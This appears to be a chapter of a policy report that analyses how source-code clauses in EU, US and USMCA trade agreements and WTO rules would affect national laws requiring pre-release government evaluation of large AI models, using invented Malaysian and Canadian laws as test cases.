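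Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that the exceptions are "reactive by design". On this view, Indian regulators could see code once an investigation or competition case had begun, but could not audit a credit-scoring or medical system before it went on sale. Kushe also sees an asymmetry, because the EU can inspect AI systems under Article 74 of its own Act while the agreement restricts India. Kushe prefers Britain's agreement with India, because a footnote in it expressly mentions "algorithmic accountability".

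The exception in Article 9.9 is broader than Kushe acknowledges. It lets regulators, courts, law enforcement and conformity assessment bodies demand source code for an "investigation, inspection or examination". Conformity assessment bodies include private ones to which a government has delegated powers. Access may be a condition of import or sale, so the exception covers checks before a product reaches the market. The purpose must be to secure compliance with laws that pursue a legitimate aim, and a footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as an example. A trade exception never creates a power to audit, so India would have to create one in its own law, and Article 9.9 would then protect the audit.

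The asymmetry therefore comes mostly from domestic law. Article 9.9 binds both sides equally, but its exception protects demands for source code made to enforce a law, so it helps the side with detailed AI legislation more. Kushe also regrets that the agreement does not require companies to keep logs and records of a system's inputs and outputs. India can require this itself because Article 9.9 restricts only access to source code.

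The words "to secure compliance" are a more serious limit. The magazines panel read them as covering only the enforcement of a law's obligations. If a panel read Article 9.9 the same way, India could demand source code to check that an AI medical device met a legal safety standard. But if no law limited a new model's dangerous abilities, a government institute that wanted the model's code to study them would have to rely on the agreement's general or security exceptions.

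The EU's 2026 agreement with Australia goes further in one respect. Article 11.13 lets authorities and conformity assessment bodies see source code "at any time", including under laws against bias, according to the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026). But the laws in question must be "consistent with this Agreement", so a testing rule that breached the national treatment duty, for example, would also lose this protection.

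| Agreement | Access to source code that the clause expressly allows |
|---|---|
| CPTPP | None for regulators, though governments may require changes to code to make it comply with the law |
| EU–Britain | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of online users |
| Britain–Ukraine | Regulators, courts and designated conformity assessment bodies, for investigations, inspections and examinations |
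| EU–India | Regulators, law enforcement, courts and conformity assessment bodies, to enforce laws with a legitimate aim |
| EU–Australia | Much the same bodies, "at any time", under laws consistent with the agreement |

The critics' complaint that these clauses block audits before release is strong against the CPTPP but weak against the two newest EU texts. The older clauses still bind governments. Britain, for example, recently joined the CPTPP and so accepted a clause written almost ten years earlier.

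### Trade secrets and the value of the clauses

Governments that sign source-code clauses mostly present them as protection for business. The UK government's *UK-India CETA chapter 12 digital trade* lists the ban on forced disclosure of source code among the agreement's safeguards for companies. India's electronics ministry described the similar clause in the India-EU agreement as a way to build trust among businesses, according to Asianet Newsable's *India-EU FTA digital trade chapter to boost paperless, secure trade*.

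Developers have good reason to worry about who holds their technology, because every evaluator with access is another possible source of a leak and a company cannot recall copied weights. The Commission's 2026 regulation requires independent experts to maintain security protocols and keep what they see confidential. It also lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging that would track the evaluators. This keeps the developer from learning what the tests are, but it removes a record that could help trace a theft.

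Jones and colleagues accept that code needs protection but doubt that source-code clauses add much. They argue that governments that practise forced disclosure have not signed these clauses, and that a company cannot normally enforce one itself. The WTO's intellectual property agreement already requires members to protect trade secrets, which companies can defend in national courts. The argument is weaker for countries that might adopt forced disclosure later. Most Favoured Nation describes digital trade rules as insurance against a future government changing its mind, and a source-code clause works the same way. Jones and colleagues also concede that the protection trade-secret law gives depends on the courts of the country concerned.

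Defenders can also point to the general exceptions. The legal scholars Mitchell, Let and Tang, whom Jones and colleagues quote, advise regulators to require source code only in exceptional cases, where a system poses a high risk to public morals, public order, life or health. Article 74 of the AI Act comes close to that advice, which makes it easier to defend in a trade dispute. But it also delays access to the code, because an authority has to try everything else first. Jones and colleagues object that trade commitments should not limit inspections this severely.

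Another objection is that trade agreements fix source-code rules before anyone knows what AI audits will require. In October 2024 the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* argued that nobody could yet tell what effective audits of complex AI systems would look like, or how much developers would have to disclose. Less than two years later, the Commission listed model weights, employee-level access and control over a running system among the things it might demand. Article 207, which dates from 2020, mentions none of them. *Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights, adds that governments find signed trade agreements very hard to revise.

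In October 2023, the United States sided with the critics and withdrew its support for source-code clauses to keep room for AI regulation, but its recent bilateral deals include such clauses again.

### Proposals to redraft the clauses

Jones and colleagues would prefer governments to drop source-code clauses. Instead, the trade-secrets articles of trade agreements could forbid only access to code that is "contrary to honest commercial practices", and state that regulating AI risks does not count as such access. Companies would keep a remedy against theft and unfair copying, and regulators would no longer need an exception for each new kind of inspection.

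If governments keep the clauses, the group proposes changes to the wording:

- Define source code narrowly and state that APIs fall outside the definition.
- Describe conformity assessment by its function, so that the exception covers any assessment by or on behalf of a regulator, whoever carries it out.
- Allow access for others who need to examine a system, such as workers' representatives and consumer organisations.
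- Allow disclosure in arbitration, mediation and other settlements outside court.

The definition should also specify whether it covers model weights. Excluding them would let governments demand weights for evaluations, but it would also remove any treaty protection against a government passing them to its own companies. A better clause would cover weights, explicitly allow access for safety evaluations and require secure handling. Kushe adds that when developers retrain a system continually, a law or treaty should identify a fixed version to audit, because otherwise a developer could change the system before the inspectors had finished.

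In May 2026 the European Parliament's resolution *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* called for digital trade agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also asked for civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms. That would be difficult under the EU's newest clauses, whose exceptions cover public authorities and the auditors who act for them. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

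The broadest proposal, from Jones and colleagues, is a carve-out for AI regulation similar to the one for privacy in the EU's agreement with New Zealand. That agreement lets each side adopt whatever measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data, and provides that nothing in it affects that protection. A similar carve-out for AI would spare negotiators from updating a list of exceptions every time the technology changes.

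The EU–India chapter gives governments more discretion over privacy than over source code. Article 9.5 lets each side set its own level of privacy protection and adopt the safeguards it deems appropriate. On source code, a footnote to Article 9.9 requires an "objective" interpretation of which aims are legitimate, so a panel could disagree with a government about whether its inspection served AI safety. The EU and India must reassess whether the chapter needs additional provisions within five years of the agreement taking effect, and they could then treat AI safety the same way as privacy.

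## AI testing requirements and the US reciprocal trade agreements of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025 the United States has signed reciprocal trade agreements with ten partners. Each partner accepts commitments about its own laws, including its digital rules, and in return the United States charges lower tariffs than it had threatened. The agreements have no panels to settle disputes. If the United States thinks a partner has broken a commitment, it can consult the partner and then raise tariffs under American law.

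### Ten agreements and a longer list of frameworks

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, then offered lower rates to governments that made a deal. Malaysia's rate fell from 24% in April to 19% by the end of July. Most of the resulting deals are frameworks, which outline what the two governments will negotiate later (Manak, *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*). The EU, Japan, South Korea, India and Vietnam have frameworks, and Britain's deal is expressly not legally binding. The ten finished agreements look more like ordinary trade treaties, but Congress had no role in them and most of the obligations fall on the partner country.

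*Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from CCIA, the American industry group that objected to Canada's streaming rules, compares the ten texts. All ten forbid discrimination against American digital services, but their rules on services in general vary more.

| Partner | Signed | Takes effect after the final notices | Duty on services in general |
|---|---|---|---|
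| Cambodia | 26 Oct 2025 | Same day | No new barriers that disadvantage US suppliers |
| Malaysia | 26 Oct 2025 | 60 days | Extends to the US what Malaysia promises others |
| El Salvador | 29 Jan 2026 | 5 days | None |
| Guatemala | 30 Jan 2026 | 30 days | None |
| Argentina | 5 Feb 2026 | 60 days | No new barriers, and action on existing ones |
| Bangladesh | 9 Feb 2026 | 60 days | No discrimination, except where its other agreements allow it |
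| Taiwan | 12 Feb 2026 | Next day | No new barriers that disadvantage US suppliers |
| Indonesia | 19 Feb 2026 | 90 days | No new barriers, and action on existing ones |
| Ecuador | 13 Mar 2026 | 30 days | No new barriers, and action on existing ones |
| Jordan | 21 Jul 2026 | 60 days | No new barriers, and action on existing ones |

Several of these agreements were still not in force months after signature, because each government must first complete its own legal procedures and notify the other. The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said in July 2026 that the government would consult MPs before deciding on ratification. Smith's *Luego de decisión sobre aranceles, Guatemala debe acelerar aplicación del Acuerdo* (2026) reported that Guatemala's agreement still needed approval on 24 July.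 The Almond Board of California's *Trade Agreement Updates Tariffs* (2026), a status table for exporters, listed the agreements with Argentina and Bangladesh as signed but not in force in May. USTR's list of the deals gives signing dates but not the dates they took effect, so it is harder to establish whether the other six are in force.

More agreements may follow. On 17 November 2026 the United States and Thailand said they had substantially concluded one, but their statement gave no tariff rates, products or starting date (Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026)). The next day Trump announced a "very big trade deal" with the Philippines, but the Philippine government made no announcement (Daily Maverick's *Trump says US has concluded ‘very big trade deal’ with Philippines* (2026)).

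### Enforcement by tariff

The US agreement with Malaysia leaves enforcement to the two governments. Under Article 7.4 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), a government that thinks the other has broken a commitment may review the agreement and act under its own domestic law. It should first seek consultations "when practicable". The agreement provides no tribunal and does not limit the size of the response. For the United States, the obvious law to use is Section 301.

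Under the same article, nothing in the agreement prevents either side from imposing extra tariffs against unfair trade practices, import surges or security threats, "or for other similar reasons". The United States can therefore raise tariffs on a partner that has kept every promise. Either side can also end the agreement with 180 days' notice, while Ecuador's agreement requires only 30.

If consultations fail, Bangladesh's agreement allows the United States to restore the tariff rate it set for Bangladesh in April 2025. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that included that rate, so the United States would need another legal basis to restore it.

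The Court's ruling also put the partners' gains in doubt. Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a general 10% surcharge, which the law limited to 150 days. On 24 July 2026 the United States began charging tariffs under Section 301 over forced labour, and The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026) reports that Malaysia got the lower rate. In November the United States proposed a second set of tariffs on countries it accuses of producing more than markets need. The proposal covers 14 economies at rates from 15% to 35%, with 18% to 25% for Malaysia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026).

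An additional 18% US tariff would raise the total on Malaysian goods from 10% to 28%. Johari told parliament on 1 December that the agreement caps the total at 19% (Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026)). He also denied that Malaysia has excess capacity, saying the United States had counted inputs that Malaysian factories buy from countries with excess capacity.

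The text gives Johari's reading limited support. In Article 1.1 the United States promises a "revised reciprocal tariff rate", but the reciprocal tariff no longer exists. The United States can also present the new duties as a remedy for unfair trade practices, which Article 7.4 permits. Malaysia can fairly argue that a cap on one tariff gives it little protection if the United States can replace that tariff with a higher one under another name, but no panel will hear that argument.

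Signing may still have bought something. Jordan's agreement secured the 10% forced-labour rate instead of 12.5%, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement*.

### A Malaysian evaluation law, clause by clause

Suppose Malaysia's reciprocal trade agreement with the United States is in force, and Malaysia bans the release of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until it passes a government evaluation. A state institute tests the model through its programming interface and may also demand its weights, source code and training records. Suppose also that no Malaysian company has trained a model that large, so the law at first affects only American and Chinese developers.

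#### Discrimination

Article 3.2 bars Malaysia from adopting measures that "discriminate against U.S. digital services" or American products distributed digitally. The law does not mention nationality, and Chinese models face the same test, but the United States could reply that the threshold spares every Malaysian developer. Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, points out that the deals do not define discrimination and that obligations based on thresholds could count as discriminatory.

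Malaysia could argue that Article 3.2 covers only open discrimination. The agreement's clauses on digital services taxes and value-added taxes forbid discrimination "in law or in fact", but Article 3.2 omits those words. The argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed, since panels have long read GATT's national treatment duty to cover a law's effects.

A footnote to Article 3.2 adds that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". Because the footnote begins "For greater certainty", it probably clarifies the duty rather than creating an exception to it. It would help Malaysia show that a neutral safety test isn't discrimination, but would do much less to defend a law that excused a state-backed Malaysian model from the test.

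Article 2.7 could add a second national treatment duty, because it extends to the United States any services commitment Malaysia has made to countries outside the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Malaysia belongs to the CPTPP, so the United States could claim services rights under a pact it withdrew from in 2017. The article does not mention the exceptions attached to those commitments. Malaysia would have to argue that they still apply, which seems the sensible reading.

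#### Access to the model

Article 3.4 poses the greatest problem for the law. It bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. The law sets such a condition by banning a model's release until the institute has examined it.

Whether a clause that mentions only source code covers model weights is disputed, but the wider wording here almost certainly covers them as technology or proprietary knowledge. Even testing a model through an interface before release might count as "access" to a technology, because the institute would be using something that customers cannot yet buy.

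The article has six exceptions. Giardini notes that Cambodia's version has only one, for specific investigations and similar proceedings.

| Exception in Article 3.4 | What it would do for the evaluation law |
|---|---|
| Source-code terms in commercial contracts | Protects voluntary deals, not a legal duty |
| Access to software that critical infrastructure depends on | Covers a model that helps run the power grid |
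| Orders to change source code so that software obeys a lawful rule | Supports an order to fix a model's software after a failed test, but gives no access |
| Government procurement | Lets ministries insist on evaluated models when they buy |
| Source code, or algorithms expressed in it, for a specific investigation, examination or similar proceeding | Comes closest, but has two gaps |
| Prudential measures | Covers models that banks and payment systems use |

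The fifth exception leaves unclear what "specific" means. Malaysia could argue that its evaluations qualify because each one examines a single named model. The United States could answer that the word excludes a standing requirement for every model. Malaysia's argument is plausible because the exception also covers an "inspection", which is often routine.

The other gap is more serious. The ban covers technology in general, but the exception covers only source code and the algorithms expressed in it, so it does not clearly cover model weights, which evaluators need most. If weights are not source code, the ban still applies to them. Malaysia would therefore have to argue that weights are source code, whereas under the EU's source-code clauses a regulator benefits if they are not.

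Malaysia's agreement has no exception of its own for protecting life or health. Article 7.1 recognises both sides' rights under the WTO agreements, including the right to "pursue other public policy objectives". That preserves Malaysia's defences against WTO complaints, but it doesn't clearly excuse a breach of Article 3.4.

A cautious government could redesign the law so that developers could release a model after submitting their own test results, and officials could demand its code only when they had a reason to investigate that model. This version would fit the fifth exception much better, but it would allow a dangerous model onto the market before any official had examined it.

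#### Models inside goods

Article 2.2 requires Malaysia to admit American goods that comply with applicable American or international standards, technical regulations or testing procedures, "without additional conformity assessment requirements". Because the article deals with goods, it would apply to an American robot or medical device with a large AI model inside, but not to an online chatbot.

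This goes well beyond the TBT Agreement, which lets a government run its own tests as long as they restrict trade no more than necessary. On a strict reading, a robot that met American electrical safety standards could enter Malaysia without an AI evaluation, even if no American rule covered the model's dangerous abilities. Malaysia would argue that a standard is "applicable" only if it addresses the same risk. It could add that the article's second paragraph targets "duplicative or unnecessary" testing, and that a test nobody else performs is not duplicative.

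Malaysia must also facilitate acceptance of American compliance procedures for goods that need no independent test in the United States. If American law let robot makers certify their own models, a Malaysian requirement for independent evaluation would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

#### Agreements with other countries

Malaysia might want to share evaluation work, for example by agreeing with the EU to accept each other's results. If it did so in a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", Article 3.3 of the US-Malaysia reciprocal trade agreement would require it to consult the United States first. The reciprocal agreement does not define those interests. A technical arrangement between two testing institutes would probably not count as a digital trade agreement.

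Malaysia's duty to consult does not give the United States a veto, but Article 5.3 gives the duty some force. If Malaysia signs a bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that harms essential American interests, and talks fail to settle the matter, the United States may terminate its agreement with Malaysia and restore the April 2025 tariff.

The agreement also requires Malaysia to align with every unilateral American export control. If the United States restricted which countries could receive a powerful model, Malaysia would have to adopt a matching restriction, even though Article 3.4 limits the access rules Malaysia can write on its own.

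### The American case and the partners' readings

American officials defend the agreements mainly as a way to open markets. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lists "digital innovators" among the Americans who will benefit. Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in October 2026 that Trump had "essentially remade" the global trading order in a year (IANS, *Trump has remade global trade order*, 2026). CCIA thinks the digital clauses could greatly expand access for American exporters if partners carry them out, and could serve as a template for later negotiations.

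There is a reasonable case for limiting duplicate tests of AI. If a hundred governments each held back a model until their own institute had examined it, the hundredth examination would add little safety and much delay. But Article 2.2 calls for Malaysia to rely on American procedures, however little they cover, and does not oblige the United States to test anything.

Partner governments describe the agreements more as protection from tariffs than as a bargain over regulation. *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, a page from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), lists stabilising trade with the United States after its tariff increases as an aim. Sun Chanthol, Cambodia's deputy prime minister, said the agreement gave investors clarity and confidence. Johari has said that Malaysia cannot backtrack on what it agreed but wants to review and renegotiate clauses it sees as unfair. Article 7.3 allows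 either side to request "reasonable modifications", which the other must consider in good faith.

The United States and Malaysia may disagree about what they signed. Giardini found that the announcement of the deal mentioned a promise not to make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund, but the agreement contains no such promise. The agreement forbids taxes on digital services only if they discriminate against American companies, so Malaysia can keep its neutral 6% tax, which raised about US$387 million in 2024. Whether the agreement allows an AI evaluation law would also depend on what counts as discrimination, which it does not define.

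### What would an exemption be worth?

Under a trade agreement with dispute panels, a country can defeat a complaint by showing that an exemption covers its law. This agreement has no panels, so the United States would decide for itself whether an exemption covered Malaysia's evaluation law, and whether to impose tariffs even if it did.

An exemption would still make some difference in American law. Section 301 normally requires the USTR to act when a foreign government violates a trade agreement, but lets it decide whether to act against other practices it finds unfair. An exempted law would no longer violate the agreement, so the USTR could choose not to act. An American developer lobbying for tariffs would have a weaker case, and Malaysian officials could cite the exemption in consultations.

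To protect Malaysia from tariffs, the exemption would also have to override Article 7.4. If it merely said that the agreement did not apply to AI safety rules, the United States could still impose extra tariffs for "other similar reasons".

Canada's cultural exemption has faults, but it limits retaliation to measures of equivalent commercial effect. To use invented figures, if Malaysia's AI evaluations cost American developers US$20 million a year and Malaysia sold US$40 billion of goods a year to the United States, one extra percentage point of tariff would raise up to US$400 million, twenty times the cost of the evaluations. Under the USMCA, Canada could ask a panel to find such a response excessive. Malaysia could complain only to the WTO, where the United States could block an adverse ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

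The lack of a panel also helps Malaysia, because nobody can rule that its law breaches the agreement or that it must repeal the law. And if the United States raises tariffs on Malaysia over forced labour and excess capacity while Malaysia is trying to honour the agreement, obeying the digital clauses gives it less security than it seemed to in 2025. A government might reasonably conclude that it also has less to lose by breaking one of them. Testing this now would be risky, though, because Malaysia is negotiating over its tariff until March 2027.

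### Has American pressure changed digital rules?

The broadest evidence comes from the Digital Policy Alert, a database of government action on the digital economy. Giardini used it to compare the eight months before and the eight months after a February 2025 US memorandum that ordered scrutiny of foreign digital rules. The database recorded 2,428 developments before the memorandum and 2,328 after, a fall of about 4%.

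The total barely moved, but developments in direct digital taxes fell by more than half and restrictions on sending data abroad by roughly a quarter, with laws and enforcement falling more than guidance. The United States had made both areas priorities, so these declines are better evidence of its pressure than the total is.

This is still weak evidence that the pressure caused the trends. Giardini presents them "without inferring causality", although the study opens by stating that the pressure is having an effect. The comparison has no control group, such as countries that depend little on American trade. The two periods also cover different parts of the year, and researchers may add entries for the later period as they find them. Some governments had begun to change their policies before Trump returned to office. India removed its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, but it had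 already dropped a 2% levy on e-commerce in 2024.

Individual cases are more persuasive when a government gives way soon after an explicit demand. Canada withdrew its digital services tax within days of an American threat. Pakistan suspended a 5% tax on foreign digital firms in July 2025. In January 2026 Trump accused South Korea's legislature of failing to carry out its trade deal and announced higher tariffs. According to Manak, the Democratic Party of Korea then promised to pass an investment bill by the end of February, and Trump withdrew the threat. The bill had nothing to do with digital rules, but the episode shows that a tariff threat can change a legislature's timetable within weeks.

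Giardini found only a limited effect on AI rules. US technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea include language on "pro-innovation" AI policy, and Britain reportedly delayed its AI law to align with the United States. The EU is the main counterexample. It promised in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but its powers to evaluate the most capable AI models took effect on schedule a year later.

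The 2026 US trade agenda, summarised in Mondaq's *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda*, commits the government to consider new Section 301 cases over partners' digital taxes and policies, and to turn its frameworks with the EU, Japan and South Korea into full agreements or something equivalent. Those governments are more likely than Malaysia to write strict AI testing laws, and their negotiators can still ask for a definition of discrimination and an exception that covers model weights.

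## A Canadian AI safety law tested against the WTO agreements and the USMCA

If Canada passed an AI safety law like the imagined Malaysian one, the United States could challenge it before a panel under either the WTO agreements or the USMCA, which have different duties and defences. The law described below and its figures are invented.

### The invented law

The Advanced Models Act has two parts. Part one covers any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before anyone releases such a model in Canada, a federal institute has 60 days to evaluate it and may demand access to its weights and source code. The rule applies whether the model is released as an online service, as a download or as part of a product.

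Part two covers models that the institute judges capable of giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, or of breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. A developer needs a licence to offer such a model to the public, and gets it only if the model's safeguards withstand the institute's attempts to defeat them.

Assume that only American firms have crossed the threshold so far, and that several Canadian developers sell smaller models.

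### A good, a service or a digital product?

At the WTO, whether an AI system is a good or a service decides which agreement applies. The USMCA partly avoids the question. Its digital trade chapter covers "digital products", which include computer programs "produced for commercial sale or distribution" that can be transmitted electronically. The three governments declined in a footnote to say whether such products are goods or services.

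| How Canadians get the model | WTO agreements | USMCA chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Online chatbot or programming interface | GATS | Services, and probably digital trade |
| Downloaded weights | Disputed | Digital trade, and perhaps services |
| Built into a robot or medical device | GATT and the TBT Agreement | Goods and technical barriers, with digital trade for the software inside |

An online chatbot fits the definition of a digital product less clearly than a download does, because the model stays on the developer's servers and only its answers reach the customer. But the definition requires that a program can be transmitted electronically, and a model's weights can be, even if the developer keeps them on its servers. A model that its developer gives away might fall outside the chapter if a panel decided that "commercial" describes distribution as well as sale.

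For an online model, Canada's WTO duties depend on its GATS schedule. Canada made no commitment on advertising, but its 1994 schedule does cover computer services, including software and data processing. Earlier rulings suggest that Canada would fail if it argued that nobody had chatbots in mind in 1994. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body held that the United States had opened its gambling market by listing "other recreational services" in its schedule, although American negotiators had never meant to do so. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), it held that general terms in a schedule can cover later technology, in that case music sold online.

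Under the USMCA, Canada must give national treatment in every service that it did not reserve in 2018. It would therefore start with more duties towards American AI firms than it ever had towards American magazine publishers.

### Does a neutral threshold discriminate?

Article 19.4 of the USMCA bars Canada from treating an American digital product less favourably than "other like digital products", and a complainant might read it broadly. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that Canada's abandoned digital services tax and its streaming payments "plainly run counter" to the article. Neither measure named American firms, so this reading seems to count a burden that falls mostly on them as discrimination. On that view, the 10²⁶ threshold would be discriminatory too.

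Canada would first argue that models above and below the threshold are not alike, and it could cite a case that it lost. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, which exported it, complained that France still allowed competing fibres made from other materials. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body ruled that a health risk can make two products unlike even if builders use them for the same purpose, and that Canada had not proved that asbestos and the competing fibres were alike. Similarly, a model that can help make a pathogen is not much like one that cannot.

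That argument works better for part two, which depends on what the institute finds, than for part one, which relies on computing power, a rough indicator of danger. If a Canadian chatbot just under the threshold sold to the same customers as an American one just over it and did equally well on tests of dangerous knowledge, the United States would build its case on comparing the two.

Even if the two are alike, Canada could argue that it treats American models no worse. The Appellate Body held in *EC – Asbestos* that a government may distinguish between like products, as long as it treats imports as a group no worse than domestic products as a group. In *Dominican Republic – Import and Sale of Cigarettes* (2005), it added that a heavier burden on an import does not prove discrimination if the burden results from something other than the product's foreign origin, such as the importer's market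 share. American developers would bear the burden because they train the largest models, and a Canadian firm that trained one as large would bear it too.

Later rulings make this harder. In disputes over European seal products (2014) and Argentina's financial rules (2016), the Appellate Body held that, under GATT and GATS, a panel at this stage asks whether a rule worsens the competitive position of imports, and considers the regulator's reasons only under the exceptions. A WTO panel could easily find that part one does this, so Canada should expect to need a defence. The risk is harder to judge under Article 19.4, which no panel has interpreted.

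Article 19.4 also covers discrimination in favour of models from outside North America, because a footnote provides that such a product can serve as the "like" product. If Canada let French models skip the evaluation because a European authority had tested them, the United States could complain even if no Canadian model existed. Subsidies fall outside the article, so Canada could pay for its own developers' safety work.

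### Models inside goods

Models built into goods are the only ones the TBT Agreement would clearly cover. Even for those, Canada could argue that part one is not a product requirement, because the institute measures what a model can do and sets no pass mark. But the evaluation also determines whether a developer needs a licence, and the licence does impose a requirement. A panel would probably treat the two parts as one testing system.

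The agreement allows such a system within limits. A government may not test a product more strictly than is necessary to be adequately confident in it. It may request only the information it needs for the assessment, and it must protect foreign firms' secrets as well as domestic firms' secrets. An institute that collected the source code of every model but rarely read it would have trouble showing that it needed the code.

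The TBT Agreement is more lenient than GATT on discrimination. It lets a rule burden imports more than domestic products if the difference comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States failed that test in *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012). It had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, which American companies made, although menthol masks the harshness of tobacco in the same way. If Canada set its threshold just above the size of the largest Canadian model, the United States could make the same complaint.

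### Access to weights and source code

Article 19.16 bars Canada from demanding the source code of American software, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of the software's import, distribution, sale or use. Part one makes access a condition of release, so it falls under the ban unless an exception applies.

The exception in Article 19.16 of the USMCA lets a "regulatory body" require a company to make code available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Malaysia's agreement has a similar phrase, but its ban is wider than its exception. In the USMCA the ban and the exception cover the same things, so Canada is better placed than Malaysia. Article 19.16 does not restrict Canada's demand for model weights if they are not source code, and the exception covers them if they are.

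The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result, which supports the first reading. Weights are numbers that a program uses as it carries out such steps, and no programmer expressed them in source code.

The United States would argue, as it could against Malaysia, that "specific" excludes a standing evaluation of every large model. Canada could reply that "inspection" and "examination" would add little to "investigation" if regulators could act only on suspicion. Under Canada's reading, the ban would still stop a government from making a developer hand its code to a local partner or a state-owned company. The American reading seems a little weaker, but Canada could avoid the risk of losing by having the institute ask for source code only when tests on the weights raised a particular concern. The exception would then cover the request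 with little room for dispute.

The exception also requires a regulatory body. A research institute that advises ministers but enforces nothing may not qualify, and a private testing company hired by the institute almost certainly does not. Parliament should therefore give the institute its own legal powers and, as the exception requires, a duty to guard against leaks.

The digital trade chapter excludes information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else handles for it, as well as measures for collecting that information. Canada could argue that weights held by the institute fall under this exclusion, so none of the chapter applies. A panel would be unlikely to accept this, because any government that demanded source code could make the same argument and Article 19.16 would never apply. The exclusion is more useful for protecting the institute's own tests and results.

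The United States could also stop an evaluation without bringing a trade case. If it barred developers from exporting the weights of their strongest models, an American firm could not lawfully send the weights to Ottawa and so could not release the model in Canada. Letting the institute's staff work on the developer's servers would reduce the problem, but the United States could restrict that access too.

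### Licensing the most dangerous models

Part two raises the issue of limits on the number of suppliers, which GATS prohibits where a government has made commitments. The USMCA's services chapter has a similar rule. A safety licence imposes a quality condition and does not limit their number. But *US – Gambling* treated a complete ban on online betting as a quota of zero. If Canada's standard were so strict that no model ever passed, the United States would describe the licence as a zero quota too.

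Refusing a licence would also stop Canadians' questions and a model's answers from crossing the border. Article 19.11 forbids restrictions on such transfers, but it has its own exception for measures "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective". The exception does not limit Canada to a fixed list of aims, though the restriction must be no greater than the aim requires.

Some ordinary licence conditions would create more legal problems than the licence itself. Canada may not make a company open an office in Canada before supplying a service from abroad. Under USMCA Article 19.12, it also may not make a company use computers located in Canada as a condition of doing business there. That article has no exception of its own, so Canada could defend a rule that dangerous models must run on Canadian servers only under the treaty's general or security exceptions. Canada does not need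 either condition to make models safe, and should leave both out.

### The general exceptions

If a panel found a breach, Canada would turn to the general exceptions in chapter 32 of the USMCA, which come from the WTO agreements. GATT's list applies to the chapters on goods and technical barriers, and part of the GATS list applies to services and digital trade. Neither list applies to the investment chapter. The United States could therefore bring a discrimination claim under that chapter over the treatment of an American developer with a Canadian subsidiary, and Canada would have no general exception to invoke.

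A panel applies the exceptions in two stages. It first asks whether the measure serves a listed aim and, in most cases, whether it is "necessary" to achieve that aim. It then asks whether the government applies the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade.

Preventing a biological attack plainly protects life and health. Preventing cyberattacks fits the life and health exception less easily, but GATS also has an exception for public order, which a government may invoke against a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Cyberattacks on hospitals or the power grid would meet that test, though offensive chatbot replies probably would not.

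*EC – Asbestos* shows how a panel tests necessity. Canada argued that France could have let builders keep using asbestos under strict controls. The Appellate Body replied that France was entitled to choose its own level of protection, that it had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and that controlled use would leave some workers exposed. An alternative makes a measure unnecessary only if the government could reasonably adopt it and it would protect people equally well. The Appellate Body also thought that a measure is easier to justify when the interest at stake is vital.

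Canada would not have the decades of medical evidence that France had, but *US – Gambling* is more encouraging. The United States defended its ban on online betting mainly with official statements and testimony about money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and public order, without demanding figures for how much harm it prevented. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), it allowed a government to rely on well-supported reasoning about future effects. Test results showing that current models can help with parts of an attack would therefore help Canada more than a forecast of catastrophe.

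The United States would still propose milder rules:

- **Developers test their own models and send in the results.** Canada could answer that this leaves the judgement to the company that profits from the release.
- **The institute tests models after release.** This is a weak alternative for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. It is a stronger one for a chatbot, because the developer can switch it off.
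- **The institute uses only the programming interface.** Canada would have to explain which dangers it could find only with the weights.
- **Canada accepts an American evaluation.** How good this alternative is depends on how thorough American testing becomes.

Canada could make its law easier to defend by treating the two kinds of release differently, for example with 60 days for downloads and a shorter period for chatbots. Routine access to source code would be the hardest feature to justify, since an evaluator learns more from the weights.

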